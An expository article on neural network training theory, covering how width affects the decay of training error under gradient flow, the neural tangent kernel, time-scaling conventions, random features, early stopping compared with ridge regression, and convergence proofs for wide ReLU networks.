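# Network width and the decay of training error under gradient flow, and what it shows about implicit regularisation

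## Gradient flow, the residual, and what "faster with width" can mean

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the function's outputs match a set of known answers. The usual training method is gradient descent, which changes the parameters in steps. Gradient flow is the idealised form of gradient descent in which the steps are infinitely small. The width of a network is the number of neurons, its basic computing units, in a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the output. Many networks are overparameterised, meaning that they have more parameters than they need to fit their training data, and gradient flow often drives their training error to zero.

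An overparameterised network can fit the same training data exactly with many functions that differ on other inputs. The training method determines which of these the network learns, although the training objective does not distinguish between them. This effect is called implicit regularisation, or implicit bias. Wide networks often train easily and also often predict well on new data. Whether width makes the training error decay faster, and whether faster decay explains which function the network learns, both depend on the model. The answer to the first question also depends on what "faster" means.

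### A network with one hidden layer

The simplest network that has a width takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes

f(x) = α(m) · [ a₁σ(b₁·x) + a₂σ(b₂·x) + … + a_mσ(b_m·x) ].

The network has m neurons. Neuron j has a list of d input weights b_j, and b_j·x is the sum of the products of matching entries in b_j and x. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function, very often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output weight a_j sets how much neuron j contributes to the output. The factor α(m) depends only on the width and stays fixed during training. Most of the confusion about width and speed comes from this factor. All the weights together form the parameter vector θ, and training starts from random values.

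The training data are n inputs x₁, …, x_n with targets y₁, …, y_n. The residual is the vector of what is still missing, r_i = y_i − f(x_i), and the squared loss is half the sum of its squared entries, L = ½(r₁² + … + r_n²). Gradient descent computes the derivative of L with respect to every parameter and moves each parameter a little way downhill, by a step size η times that derivative. If η shrinks to zero, and time t counts η for every step taken, the jumps merge into a smooth path that obeys

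dθ/dt = −∇L(θ),

where ∇L is the list of all those derivatives. This is gradient flow. Theorists like it for a practical reason, which *Gradient Flow Convergence Guarantee for General Neural Network Architectures* (2025) states openly: discrete step sizes complicate the analysis and draw attention away from the more important points. The price is that gradient flow has no step size at all, so a statement about flow time is not yet a statement about the number of steps on a computer.

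### The residual equation

Two applications of the chain rule turn the flow of the parameters into a flow of the errors. Take a single parameter θ_p. When it changes, each r_i falls by exactly as much as f(x_i) rises, so the derivative of L with respect to θ_p is −Σ_i r_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p. Gradient flow therefore moves the parameter at the velocity

dθ_p/dt = Σ_i r_i ∂f(x_i)/∂θ_p.

Now take any input x, whether or not it belongs to the training data. The output there changes only because the parameters change, and its rate of change is the sum, over all parameters, of the output's sensitivity to the parameter times the parameter's velocity. Substituting the velocity gives

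df_t(x)/dt = Σ_i K_t(x, x_i) r_i(t), with K_t(x, x′) = Σ_p ∂f(x)/∂θ_p · ∂f(x′)/∂θ_p.

The function K_t is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced as the central object for describing training. Its value at a pair of inputs is large and positive when a small parameter change that raises the output at one of them also raises it at the other. Evaluated at all pairs of training inputs it becomes an n-by-n matrix, for which the same symbol K_t serves. The targets do not move, so the residual changes at minus the rate of the outputs:

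dr/dt = −K_t r(t).

This equation holds exactly at every width, for any network with the required derivatives. It is difficult to solve because K_t depends on the current parameters and so usually changes during training. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023) show in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* that the kernel's rate of change involves second derivatives of the network. Describing how those derivatives evolve generally requires further equations, so in general the system never closes.

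It does close when the kernel is constant. A tangent kernel matrix is symmetric, so it has n mutually perpendicular directions v₁, …, v_n, its eigenvectors, along which multiplication by K only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factors are the eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_n, and here none of them is negative. Write c_i for the share of the residual that points along v_i. The matrix equation then falls apart into n separate equations, dc_i/dt = −λ_i c_i, with the solutions

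c_i(t) = exp(−λ_i t) c_i(0).

The shares of the residual with large eigenvalues vanish early. Eventually only the share with the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, is left, so λ_min sets the speed of the end of training. If λ_min is zero, that share never shrinks, and the network cannot fit arbitrary targets. The eigenvalues can differ widely. For a network of width 10,000 on a batch of 512 handwritten digits, Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest as 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The share along the first direction shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in 22 units of time, while the share along the second takes more than 900 units to shrink as much. The other 509 directions have even smaller eigenvalues.

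How fast the loss falls depends on the targets as well as the kernel. A tutorial by RBC Borealis reproduces a comparison between true and randomly shuffled labels for CIFAR images, using the same inputs and kernel. The true labels lie mostly along directions with large eigenvalues, while the random labels spread evenly over all directions, so the loss falls more slowly for the random labels.

The loss can still be bounded when the kernel changes, provided that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue never drops below some positive λ. The loss changes at the rate −r·(K_t r), which is then at most −λ(r₁² + … + r_n²), or −2λL, so L(t) ≤ L(0) exp(−2λt). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, puts this step at the centre of convergence proofs for wide networks. The bound holds however far the kernel moves under this condition, but proofs for very wide networks under one particular scaling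 also show that it hardly moves.

### The fitted function as a sum over the history of the residual

The equation for df_t(x)/dt held for every input x, so integrating it over time gives the function at the end of training:

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + ∫ K_t(x, X) r(t) dt,

where X stands for the n training inputs, K_t(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and each of them, and the integral runs from time zero to infinity. At every moment each training example pushes the whole function in the direction K_t(·, x_i), with a strength equal to its remaining residual. The finished function is the starting function plus all these pushes.

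With a constant kernel the integral has a closed form. The integral of exp(−Kt) over all time is the inverse matrix K⁻¹, and so

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)).

If the network starts from the zero function, f_∞ is the minimum-norm interpolator. Of all the functions that fit the data exactly, it has the smallest norm in the function space defined by the kernel K. Multiplying the kernel by ten makes the residual decay ten times as fast but leaves f_∞ unchanged, because the factor cancels between K(x, X) and K⁻¹. Faster decay alone therefore doesn't change which interpolator the network reaches.

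With a moving kernel, the timing does affect the final function, as an artificial example shows. Suppose there is one training example, and the kernel has shape A until time T and shape B afterwards, with both shapes giving the residual the same decay rate λ. The total change in the function is then a mixture of the changes that A and B would each have produced alone, with weight 1 − exp(−λT) on A's and exp(−λT) on B's. The mixture is 95 per cent A if λT is 3, and about 90 per cent B if λT is 0.1. Both runs end with zero training error, but they generally disagree away from the training point. The mixture depends on how much of the residual has gone by the time the kernel changes, and so on how fast the residual decays relative to how soon the kernel changes, which is independent of the unit of time.

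*On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) bases its criterion for "lazy" training on the same comparison. Training is lazy when the loss falls substantially before the network's derivatives change noticeably, so the network behaves throughout training like its linear approximation at initialisation.

The integral also matters for the infinite-width limit. Many theorems show that the function at a fixed time T approaches a limit as m grows. To extend this to the fully trained function, we need a single T after which the function changes little at every width. The change after T is at most a constant (a bound on the kernel row) times the integral of the residual's length from T onwards. If the residual's length stays below R·exp(−λt) with the same R and λ for all widths, that integral is at most R·exp(−λT)/λ, so one sufficiently large T works for every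 network. The argument fails if λ shrinks towards zero as the width grows, or if the only available bound decays like 1/t, since the integral of 1/t from T onwards is infinite. The fully trained function may still have a limit in these cases, but proving it requires a different argument.

### Four meanings of "faster"

The claim that wider networks train faster can mean that their error follows a faster law of decay. An error that falls like exp(−t) reaches a thousandth of its initial size at about t = 7 and a millionth at about t = 14, while an error that falls like 1/t reaches them at about t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000. Rescaling time by a constant cannot turn one law into the other, so this is the most robust of the four meanings. It is also the hardest to identify from a measured curve, because a sum of many exponentials with widely spread eigenvalues can look like a power of t for a long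 time.

The claim can also mean a larger rate constant within the same decay law, for example exp(−2t) in place of exp(−t). A rate constant has units of inverse time, so comparing the constants of two networks makes sense only if time is measured on the same scale for both.

Often the claim is about the time needed to reach a given error, which may rank networks differently than their rate constants do. Suppose two networks start with a residual that has a component of 10 along one eigenvector and 1 along another, and that the corresponding eigenvalues are 1 and 0.01 for network P and 0.2 and 0.02 for network Q. P reduces the residual's length to 2 at a time of about 1.7, and Q at about 8.5. To reach 0.1, however, P needs a time of 230 and Q needs 115, so which network is faster depends on the target error. Where the error levels off above zero, a wider network may also reach the target sooner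 simply because its error levels off lower. *A Solvable Model of Adaptive Learning Rate Rescaling* (2026) describes cases in which wider models reach a target loss sooner "trivially", with some of the benefit due to the lower floor.

Finally, a practitioner may care about the number of steps at the largest step size that remains stable. For a constant kernel, one step of gradient descent multiplies the residual share along v_i by 1 − ηλ_i. If η exceeds 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue, the share along that direction grows at every step and training blows up. With the safe choice η = 1/λ_max, the slowest share shrinks by the factor 1 − λ_min/λ_max per step. The number of steps thus depends on the ratio of the extreme eigenvalues and is indifferent to the overall size of the kernel. A kernel ten times as large forces a step a tenth as long, and the gain disappears. *The Principles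 of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) derives the general rule: the product of step size and kernel has to stay of order one as the width grows, so a kernel that grows in proportion to the width requires a step size that shrinks in inverse proportion. (The count of steps also ignores their cost. A step of a one-hidden-layer network ten times as wide takes about ten times as much arithmetic.)

In real experiments, width can make training faster in one of these senses but not in another. Jacot and colleagues trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000 towards a target that differed from the starting function along a single eigenvector, and were surprised that the narrower networks converged faster. They suggest that a narrow network's kernel grows during training, which has the same effect as a larger step size. They add that a wide network's kernel is more stable, so the network can in principle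 take larger steps. They warn against comparing speeds by counting steps without accounting for both effects. The result is tentative because there were only two runs per width, but the warning applies to any such comparison.

In *From Sublinear to Linear*, Aich, Aich and Wade (2025) trained networks of several widths to distinguish two classes of handwritten digits, using a step size of 0.001 throughout. At width 1,024, the parameters left the neighbourhood of their starting point in which the theory guarantees exponential decay, ending at a distance of 1.870. Halving the step size reduced that distance to 0.158 and kept the parameters within the neighbourhood. A kernel that grows with width would produce this pattern, but failure at a single width is weak evidence for that cause. The experiment does show that using the same step size for every width can affect the comparison between them.

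### The clock problem

How large the kernel is at a given width depends on the factor α(m). For the one-hidden-layer network, the sum over parameters in the definition of K_t can be worked out explicitly, as *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized models* (2023) does:

K(x, x′) = α(m)² Σ_j [ σ(b_j·x) σ(b_j·x′) + a_j² σ′(b_j·x) σ′(b_j·x′) x·x′ ].

The first term comes from changing the output weights and the second from changing the input weights; σ′ is the derivative of σ. If the weights a_j and b_j are independent random numbers whose size does not depend on m, the sum has m terms of similar size and grows like m. The whole kernel therefore has size m·α(m)², and Chizat and colleagues show that the kernel divided by this quantity converges to a fixed limit as m grows.

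Three choices of α(m) are common. The first sums the neurons, with α = 1. Kernel scaling divides the sum by √m, which keeps the kernel at a fixed size. Mean-field scaling divides the sum by m, which would make the kernel shrink like 1/m, but the usual definition also speeds up time by a factor of m to compensate. The table compares these choices for a network that starts with zero output and has targets of ordinary size. The last column comes from multiplying a neuron's velocity, which is proportional to α, by the fitting time, which is proportional to 1/(mα²).

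| Scaling | α(m) | Size of the kernel | Time needed to fit, before any change of clock | Distance each neuron moves while fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | grows like m | shrinks like 1/m | shrinks like 1/m |
| Kernel scaling | 1/√m | fixed | fixed | shrinks like 1/√m |
| Mean-field scaling, time not sped up | 1/m | shrinks like 1/m | grows like m | fixed |

The theorems in the fourth column appear to contradict each other, since width speeds training up in one, makes no difference in another, and slows it down in the third. But a tenfold speed-up from tenfold width under a plain sum may be only a change in the unit of time. In one case, the difference in speed is exactly that. If every neuron in a network with mean-field scaling is replaced by ten identical copies, the sum and its divisor both grow tenfold, so the function stays the same. Each neuron now moves at a tenth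 of its former velocity, as the factor 1/m in the equations of motion in *The Quenching-Activation Behavior of the Gradient Descent Dynamics* (2020) implies. The wider network therefore passes through the same sequence of functions but takes ten times as long. If time is sped up in each network by a factor of its width m, the two training curves coincide.

Such conversions are common in the literature, and some are easy to miss. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (2021) compares two gradient flows that differ only in their time scale, one running faster by a power of the width. The experiments in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) multiply the network's output by a factor α and divide the step size by α² to compensate. Otherwise the step size would be too large for networks with large α, and networks with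 small α would take too long to train. Jacot and colleagues used a step size of 1.0, which looks very large, but they explain that with their factors of 1/√m it behaves much like a step size of 0.01 in a conventional network of width 100.

Rescaling time does not, however, change the last column of the table, which shows how far each neuron moves. Under the first two scalings each neuron barely moves when m is large, while under mean-field scaling it moves a finite distance. Chizat and colleagues give the general condition that wide networks of this kind become lazy whenever m·α(m) grows without bound, and α = 1/m is the critical case where this fails. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023) likewise stresses that a linear model approximates a wide network well only under a specific scaling of the weights. Kernel scaling and mean-field scaling therefore give different models at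 large width, whatever the unit of time.

The conventional set-up in software is harder to handle than any row of the table. It has no factor in front, but it draws the output weights at random with a size of about 1/√m. The output weights' part of the kernel still grows like m, while the input weights' part stays fixed, so no single change of time unit can make the training speeds of both layers comparable across widths.

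### What to ask of each model

It is best to ask how the residual depends on width before asking whether width "helps". An answer has to specify the decay law, its constants and how time is measured, and ideally the number of stable steps. The theory is far advanced for kernel scaling, but for mean-field scaling, *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) still lists finite-width convergence guarantees under realistic assumptions as an open problem.

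Fast decay of the training error does not guarantee that the fitted function has a limit as m grows, and a limit can exist without any gain in speed. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020) trained networks with one hidden layer on 1,000 small images and scaled the starting weights and step sizes with width in several ways. Mean-field scaling, kernel scaling and an intermediate choice each approached a different limit, while the default scaling with unadjusted step sizes approached none. Where a limit exists, one can also measure how fast the network approaches it as width increases. In linear residual networks (networks without a nonlinear activation, in which each layer adds a correction to its input), *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) finds that, throughout training, the distance between the network's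 output and its limit shrinks roughly like 1/√m as m grows.

The remaining question is which interpolator gradient flow converges to, out of all the functions with zero residual. If the targets contain noise, the answer also determines whether fitting them exactly increases error on new data, which is the subject of work on benign overfitting. An experiment by Chizat and colleagues shows how little one can infer about this from the training error. They used a fixed "teacher" network of three neurons to generate targets for 100-dimensional inputs, then trained wider "student" networks on them by gradient descent until convergence. As the width m grew, students with a factor of 1/√m predicted poorly on new inputs, while the error of students with a factor of 1/m stayed close to zero.

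## Networks with fixed random hidden neurons

Width has its simplest effect in a network that trains only its output weights. Draw the input weights b₁, …, b_m independently at random, freeze them, and start every output weight a_j at zero. This is the random features model. Write h_j(x) = σ(b_j·x) for the response of neuron j to the input x. With kernel scaling, the network computes

f(x) = (1/√m) · [ a₁h₁(x) + … + a_m h_m(x) ].

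The frozen weights contribute nothing to the tangent kernel, which is therefore

K_m(x, x′) = (1/m) · [ h₁(x)h₁(x′) + … + h_m(x)h_m(x′) ].

K_m is the average of m independent one-neuron kernels. The subscript now stands for the width, since this kernel doesn't change during training. The residual starts at y and obeys r(t) = exp(−K_m t) y exactly. The matrix exp(−K_m t) has the same eigenvectors as K_m, with each eigenvalue λ_i of K_m replaced by exp(−λ_i t).

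The outputs depend linearly on the trained weights, so the squared loss is convex and gradient flow cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. *Gradient Descent on Infinitely Wide Neural Networks* (Bach and Chizat, 2021) contrasts the strong guarantees for such linear models with the much weaker ones for networks that also train their hidden weights. Here, only a zero eigenvalue of the kernel matrix can keep the training error from reaching zero. An average of m one-neuron kernels has at most m nonzero eigenvalues, so a network with fewer neurons than training examples cannot fit arbitrary targets. In this model, overparameterised means that m exceeds n, the number of training examples.

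### Why more neurons help on average

The expected value of K_m at every width is the limit kernel K_∞(x, x′), the average of h(x)h(x′) over all possible random neurons. Because widening the network does not enlarge the kernel on average, any gain in speed is more than a rescaling of time. Greater width reduces the random variation of K_m around K_∞.

To compare neighbouring widths, take a network with m + 1 neurons and remove neuron j. Let Q_j be the kernel of the m neurons that remain. There are m + 1 ways to remove a neuron, and each one-neuron kernel survives in m of them, so

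K_{m+1} = (Q₁ + … + Q_{m+1}) / (m + 1).

Each Q_j is the kernel of m independent random neurons, so it has the same distribution as K_m. The wider network's kernel is an average of kernels of narrower networks.

It follows that the expected smallest eigenvalue cannot fall as m grows. The smallest eigenvalue λ_min(K) of a symmetric matrix K is the minimum of v·Kv over all vectors v of length one. For each such v, v·K_{m+1}v is the average of the v·Q_j v, each of which is at least λ_min(Q_j). Hence λ_min(K_{m+1}) is at least the average of the λ_min(Q_j), which is an instance of the fact that λ_min is a concave function of the matrix. Taking expectations on both sides gives the result.

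The same holds for the worst possible target. If the target lies along the direction the network learns most slowly, the share of the squared residual left at time t is exp(−2tλ_min). Because λ_min is concave in the kernel and the exponential is convex and decreasing in λ_min, this share is convex in the kernel, so its expectation cannot rise with m.

For a typical target, let y point in a random direction, with all directions equally likely and independent of the neurons. Each eigenvector of K_m then carries 1/n of the squared length of y on average, and the expected share left at time t is

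(1/n) · E[ tr exp(−2tK_m) ],

where the trace tr is the sum of the eigenvalues. It remains to show that this trace is convex in the kernel. Write g(λ) = exp(−2tλ), and let v₁, …, v_n be the eigenvectors of K_{m+1}. Then tr g(K_{m+1}) is the sum over i of g(v_i·K_{m+1}v_i). Each number v_i·K_{m+1}v_i is the average over j of v_i·Q_j v_i. Since g is convex, the trace is at most the average over j of Σ_i g(v_i·Q_j v_i).

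For a fixed j, v_i·Q_j v_i is a weighted average of the eigenvalues of Q_j, with weights equal to the squared overlaps between v_i and the eigenvectors of Q_j. Because g is convex, g(v_i·Q_j v_i) is at most the average of g at those eigenvalues, with the same weights. Over all i, the weights on each eigenvalue add up to one, so the sum of g(v_i·Q_j v_i) over i is at most tr g(Q_j). Taking expectations then shows that, for targets with a random direction, the expected squared residual cannot rise with m at any time t.

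Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, apply the leave-one-out step to averages of predictions and trace the underlying theorem to Marshall and Proschan in 1965. They also show that the members need not be independent, only exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Identical distributions alone are not enough, because adding a third member that copies the first makes an average of two independent members worse.

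### Two training points

A small example shows the size of the gain. Suppose that there are two training points and that each neuron responds to only one of them, chosen by a fair coin toss, with a kernel entry of 2. A single neuron then has a kernel matrix with diagonal entries (2, 0) or (0, 2) and zeros elsewhere. If N of the m neurons respond to the first point, the squared residual there shrinks by the factor exp(−4tN/m). Each neuron contributes independently a factor of exp(−4t/m) or 1, with equal probability, so the expected share left at time t is

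((1 + exp(−4t/m)) / 2)^m.

The second point has the same expectation, so in this example the formula holds for every target. As m grows it approaches exp(−2t).

| Width m | Share left at t = 1 | Share left at t = 5 | Share never fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.322 | 0.250 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.165 | 0.0035 | 0.00098 |
| 100 | 0.138 | 0.000075 | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| Limit | 0.135 | 0.000045 | 0 |

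With two neurons, half of all networks have one neuron on each point and a training error of 0.135 at t = 1. The other half have both neurons on the same point and an error of 0.509, so the average is 0.322. Doubling the decay rate at one point does not make up for having no neuron on the other. If a third neuron copies the first, the average rises to 0.338, as expected from Mattei and Garreau's counterexample.

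The gain from adding neurons levels off, because for large m the expected share of error left exceeds its infinite-width limit by a fraction of only about 2t²/m. At t = 1, widening a network beyond 100 neurons therefore lowers this share by at most about 2 per cent. The width needed depends on the training time, however. At t = 5, a network of ten neurons leaves on average more than 70 times as much error as the limit. Part of this gap is permanent, because some narrow networks never fit the data at all. All m neurons miss a given point with probability 2⁻ᵐ, which is also the expected share left after infinite training.

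The expected smallest eigenvalue is 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.625 for one, two, three and four neurons. It is the same for two and three neurons, which is why the theorem guarantees only that it never decreases as neurons are added.

### Targets for which width can hurt

The proof averages over the direction of the target vector y, which lets it use the fact that the trace of exp(−2tK) is convex in K. It does not extend to every fixed y, because y·exp(−2tK)y need not be convex in K.

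A wider network can train more slowly than a narrower one, as an example with two training inputs shows. The inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 1, and each ReLU neuron has input weights (10, −1) or (2, 1) with equal probability. The first type of neuron outputs 10 and 0 on the two inputs, and the second type outputs 2 and 1. At t = 0.25, the expected share of the squared residual remaining is 0.337 with one neuron, 0.357 with two and 0.378 in the limit of infinite width.

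This happens because the residual at the first input helps to fit the second. When the only neuron has responses (2, 1), the error at the first input increases its output weight, which raises the output at both inputs. Adding a neuron with responses (10, 0) removes the error at the first input almost at once, so that error does much less to raise the output at the second. The order reverses later in training, because single neurons leave an average residual of 0.3 permanently, while the residual under the limit kernel goes to zero.

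### The function at the end of training

Since the kernel is constant and the network starts from zero, gradient flow ends at the minimum-norm interpolator. The output weights show why. Collect the scaled responses h_j(x_i)/√m in a matrix Φ with n rows and m columns, so that the outputs on the training data are Φa and the kernel matrix is K = ΦΦᵀ. Suppose that K is invertible. Gradient flow obeys da/dt = Φᵀr, so at every moment the weights move along a combination of the rows of Φ. Starting from zero, they can never leave the space that those rows span. The only point in that space that fits the data is a = ΦᵀK⁻¹y, which gives

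f(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ y.

Let a′ be any other set of output weights that fits the data. Since a and a′ fit the same targets, Φ(a′ − a) = 0, so a′ − a is perpendicular to every row of Φ and therefore to a. By Pythagoras, |a′|² = |a|² + |a′ − a|², so a is the shortest weight vector that fits the data. The function f is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator, where the norm of a function is the length of the shortest output-weight vector that produces it. If training starts from other output weights, the same argument shows that it ends at the interpolating weights closest to the start.

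The tendency towards short weight vectors comes from the starting point and the directions in which gradient flow can move, but it also depends on how the parameters enter the model. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, describe the same kind of linear problem in which each coefficient is a product of several trained numbers. From a small starting point, gradient flow then ends close to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to have many zeros.

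As m grows, K_m approaches K_∞, and if K_∞(X, X) is invertible, the fitted function approaches K_∞(x, X) K_∞(X, X)⁻¹y. Width therefore affects the fitted function by changing the shape of the kernel.

A constant factor c in the kernel has no such effect, because it cancels from the final function. It does not change the path to that function either. The function at time t is

f_t(x) = K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (I − exp(−tK)) y,

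where I is the identity matrix. Replacing K by cK only turns t into ct, so the network passes through exactly the same functions c times as fast.

Conversely, two models can have the same training curve but learn different functions. Take one training input x₁ with K(x₁, x₁) = 1 and target y. The residual is y·exp(−t), whatever the kernel is elsewhere. At another input x, the final prediction is K(x, x₁)·y, which could be 0.9y for one kernel and 0.1y for another.

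### Stopping before the end

The speed of training affects the result when training stops early. By time t, the network has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−λt) of the target's component along a kernel eigenvector with eigenvalue λ. Two networks with kernels K and 10K that stop training at the same time are therefore at different points on the same path.

Ridge regression, a standard method with an explicit penalty, has an effect similar to early stopping. It minimises the squared residual plus ρ|a|², where ρ sets the strength of the penalty, and it fits a share λ/(λ + ρ) along the same eigenvector. If ρ = 1/t, early stopping and ridge regression fit shares of 0.095 and 0.091 when λt is 0.1, 0.632 and 0.5 when λt is 1, and 0.99995 and 0.909 when λt is 10. Stopping later corresponds to a weaker penalty. Making the kernel ten times larger with the same stopping time corresponds to a penalty about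 a tenth as strong. If the network's output is a plain sum of its neurons, making the network ten times wider has this effect unless the training time is also reduced.

Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, turned the resemblance into a bound. They assume that the targets come from a linear model with true weights, plus noise of variance s². Let β be the component of the true weights along the direction with eigenvalue λ. The expected squared error of the learned weights in that direction is

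β² exp(−2λt) + s² (1 − exp(−λt))² / λ.

The first term is the signal that gradient flow has yet to learn, and the second is the noise it has already learned. For ridge regression with ρ = 1/t, the corresponding terms are β²/(1 + λt)² and s²λt²/(1 + λt)². Since exp(−z) is at most 1/(1 + z), the first term for gradient flow is never larger than the one for ridge regression. Its second term can be larger, but by a factor of at most 1.2985², or about 1.69, because 1 − exp(−z) never exceeds 1.2985·z/(1 + z). Summing over the directions shows that the error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression at every time t.

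The two can be much closer. In a simulation by Ali and colleagues with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio never exceeded 1.22, and it was 1.0036 with the best stopping time and the best penalty. For predictions on new inputs, they proved the bound of 1.69 only on average over true weights with no preferred direction, and left the general case open.

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*, removed the restriction on direction, but they needed stronger assumptions about the inputs and a constant that may exceed 1.69. They also found problems in which early stopping is far better than ridge regression with the best penalty. In one class of these problems, the eigenvalues of the input covariance fall like 1/i² and the target lies mostly along the leading directions. The error of stopped gradient descent then falls at least as fast as n^(−8/9), while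 that of ridge regression can fall no faster than n^(−4/5). The reason may be that, as the shares above show, ridge regression still misses 9 per cent of a strong signal at λt = 10, when gradient flow has fitted almost all of it.

However, early stopping is not always a good regulariser. Wu and colleagues construct a problem with one strong direction and at least n² very weak ones in which gradient descent has an error of at least order n^(−0.2), whatever the stopping time and even without noise. Stochastic gradient descent, which here uses each example once, reaches an error of order (log n)/n. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024) shows that adding early stopping to ridge regression helps only when the explicit penalty is below its optimal value.

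The choice of stopping time matters most for random features when m is close to n. The smallest eigenvalue can then be positive but tiny. Fitting the last part of the residual requires very large output weights, and even the minimum-norm interpolator can predict badly. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *The Slow Deterioration of the Generalization Error of the Random Feature Model*, trained such networks on 500 images of handwritten zeros and ones. The test error of the minimum-norm interpolator peaked sharply near m = 500. After a million steps of gradient descent, however, the test error fell as width increased, except for a small bump at 500. The peak became visible only after about 100 million steps.

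The tiny eigenvalues make the final error on new inputs large, but they also delay its growth. Along a direction with eigenvalue λ, the output weights have grown by time t to (1 − exp(−λt))/√λ times the target's component. This factor is at most 1/√λ and at most t√λ, and the smaller of these bounds never exceeds √t. Ma and colleagues deduce that, with high probability, the error on new inputs grows after any moment by at most a constant times the square root of the additional time. In a simulation with m = n = 500, the test error stayed low from a time of about 10 to about a million, and it approached its high final value only after a billion.

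Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, computed how the training and test errors change over the whole of training for random features and noisy linear targets, in the limit where m, n and the input dimension grow in fixed proportion. Their derivation assumes without proof that certain random quantities settle to their averages, but the formulas agree closely with simulations. At m = n, stopping between times 1 and 10 gives a lower test error than training to the end. For m much larger than n, the test error falls twice, at widely separated times, and the second fall comes long after the training error has levelled off.

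## Wide ReLU networks whose weights barely move

When gradient flow trains the input weights as well as the output weights, the tangent kernel no longer stays constant. But under kernel scaling, each neuron moves only about 1/√m while the network fits the data, so the kernel changes less in wider networks. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler showed in 2018 that, for smooth activations, the kernel of an infinitely wide network stays fixed over any finite training time. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Póczos and colleagues, 2018) then proved that the kernel of a finite-width ReLU network stays close to its initial value for all time, and that the training error goes to zero.

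### Why the kernel cannot leave its starting region

Du and colleagues study a network with one hidden layer, a factor of 1/√m, input weights drawn from a standard Gaussian, and output weights of +1 or −1 that stay fixed. The inputs have length one and the targets are bounded. (They also treat the case in which both layers train. The decay rate is the same, and the required width grows only by a logarithmic factor.)

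A ReLU neuron is on at an input x if b_j·x is at least zero, and off otherwise. Only neurons that are on pass a gradient to their input weights, so the tangent kernel is

K_t(x, x′) = (x·x′) × (the share of neurons that are on at both x and x′).

At random initialisation, this share approaches (π − φ)/(2π) as m grows, where φ is the angle between x and x′. The resulting limit kernel is K_∞, and λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of K_∞(X, X). Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel. Every diagonal entry of K_∞(X, X) is ½, so λ₀ is at most ½, with equality when the inputs are mutually perpendicular. λ₀ is small when inputs are similar. For example, a training set of two inputs at an angle of 0.1 radians has a λ₀ of about 0.018.

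The first step of the proof is to show that the kernel at time zero, K₀, is close to K_∞ when m is large, because K₀ is an average over m independent neurons. A width of order (n²/λ₀²)·log(n/δ) is enough for the smallest eigenvalue of K₀ to be at least ¾λ₀, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The next step is to find how far the weights can move before the kernel deteriorates. The kernel changes only when neurons switch on or off at training inputs. If no neuron's weights have moved by more than a distance R, then neuron j can have switched at x_i only if b_j·x_i started between −R and R. Since b_j·x_i has a standard Gaussian distribution, it starts in that range with probability below 0.8R. Each kernel entry depends on two inputs, so it changes by at most 1.6R on average. Adding up the changes in all n² entries shows that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2 if R is a small constant times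 δλ₀/n².

As long as the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the residual equation gives

|r(t)|² ≤ exp(−λ₀t)·|r(0)|².

This decay limits how far the weights travel. The velocity of neuron j is at most (1/√m)·(|r₁| + … + |r_n|), which is at most √(n/m)·|r(t)|. The length |r(t)| shrinks at least as fast as exp(−λ₀t/2), and integrating over all time gives

distance travelled by neuron j ≤ 2√n·|r(0)| / (λ₀√m).

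(Du and colleagues print this bound without the 2, because they use the decay rate of |r|² for |r|. The slip does not change the order of the required width.)

The argument so far is circular, since the decay depends on the kernel, the kernel on the distance the neurons travel, and the distance on the decay. A large enough width m removes the circularity by making the bound on the distance smaller than R. If some neuron were the first to reach distance R, at time T, the kernel would have guaranteed exponential decay up to T, so the distance bound would hold at T. But that bound places the neuron strictly inside R, a contradiction. So no neuron ever reaches distance R, and the residual decays exponentially for all time.

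The condition is that m be at least a constant times n⁵|r(0)|²/(λ₀⁴δ²). Since |r(0)|² is of order n/δ with high probability, a width of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) suffices.

### The guaranteed rate does not improve with width

As Du and colleagues point out, the exponent in the theorem contains λ₀ but not m, so beyond the required width, a network with ten times as many neurons gets the same guaranteed rate. Their theorem for ordinary gradient descent allows a step size η of order λ₀/n² and guarantees that each step multiplies the squared residual by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2. Neither quantity depends on m, so extra width does not reduce the guaranteed number of steps either. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar step-size threshold for deep networks, 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are eigenvalues of the limit kernel.

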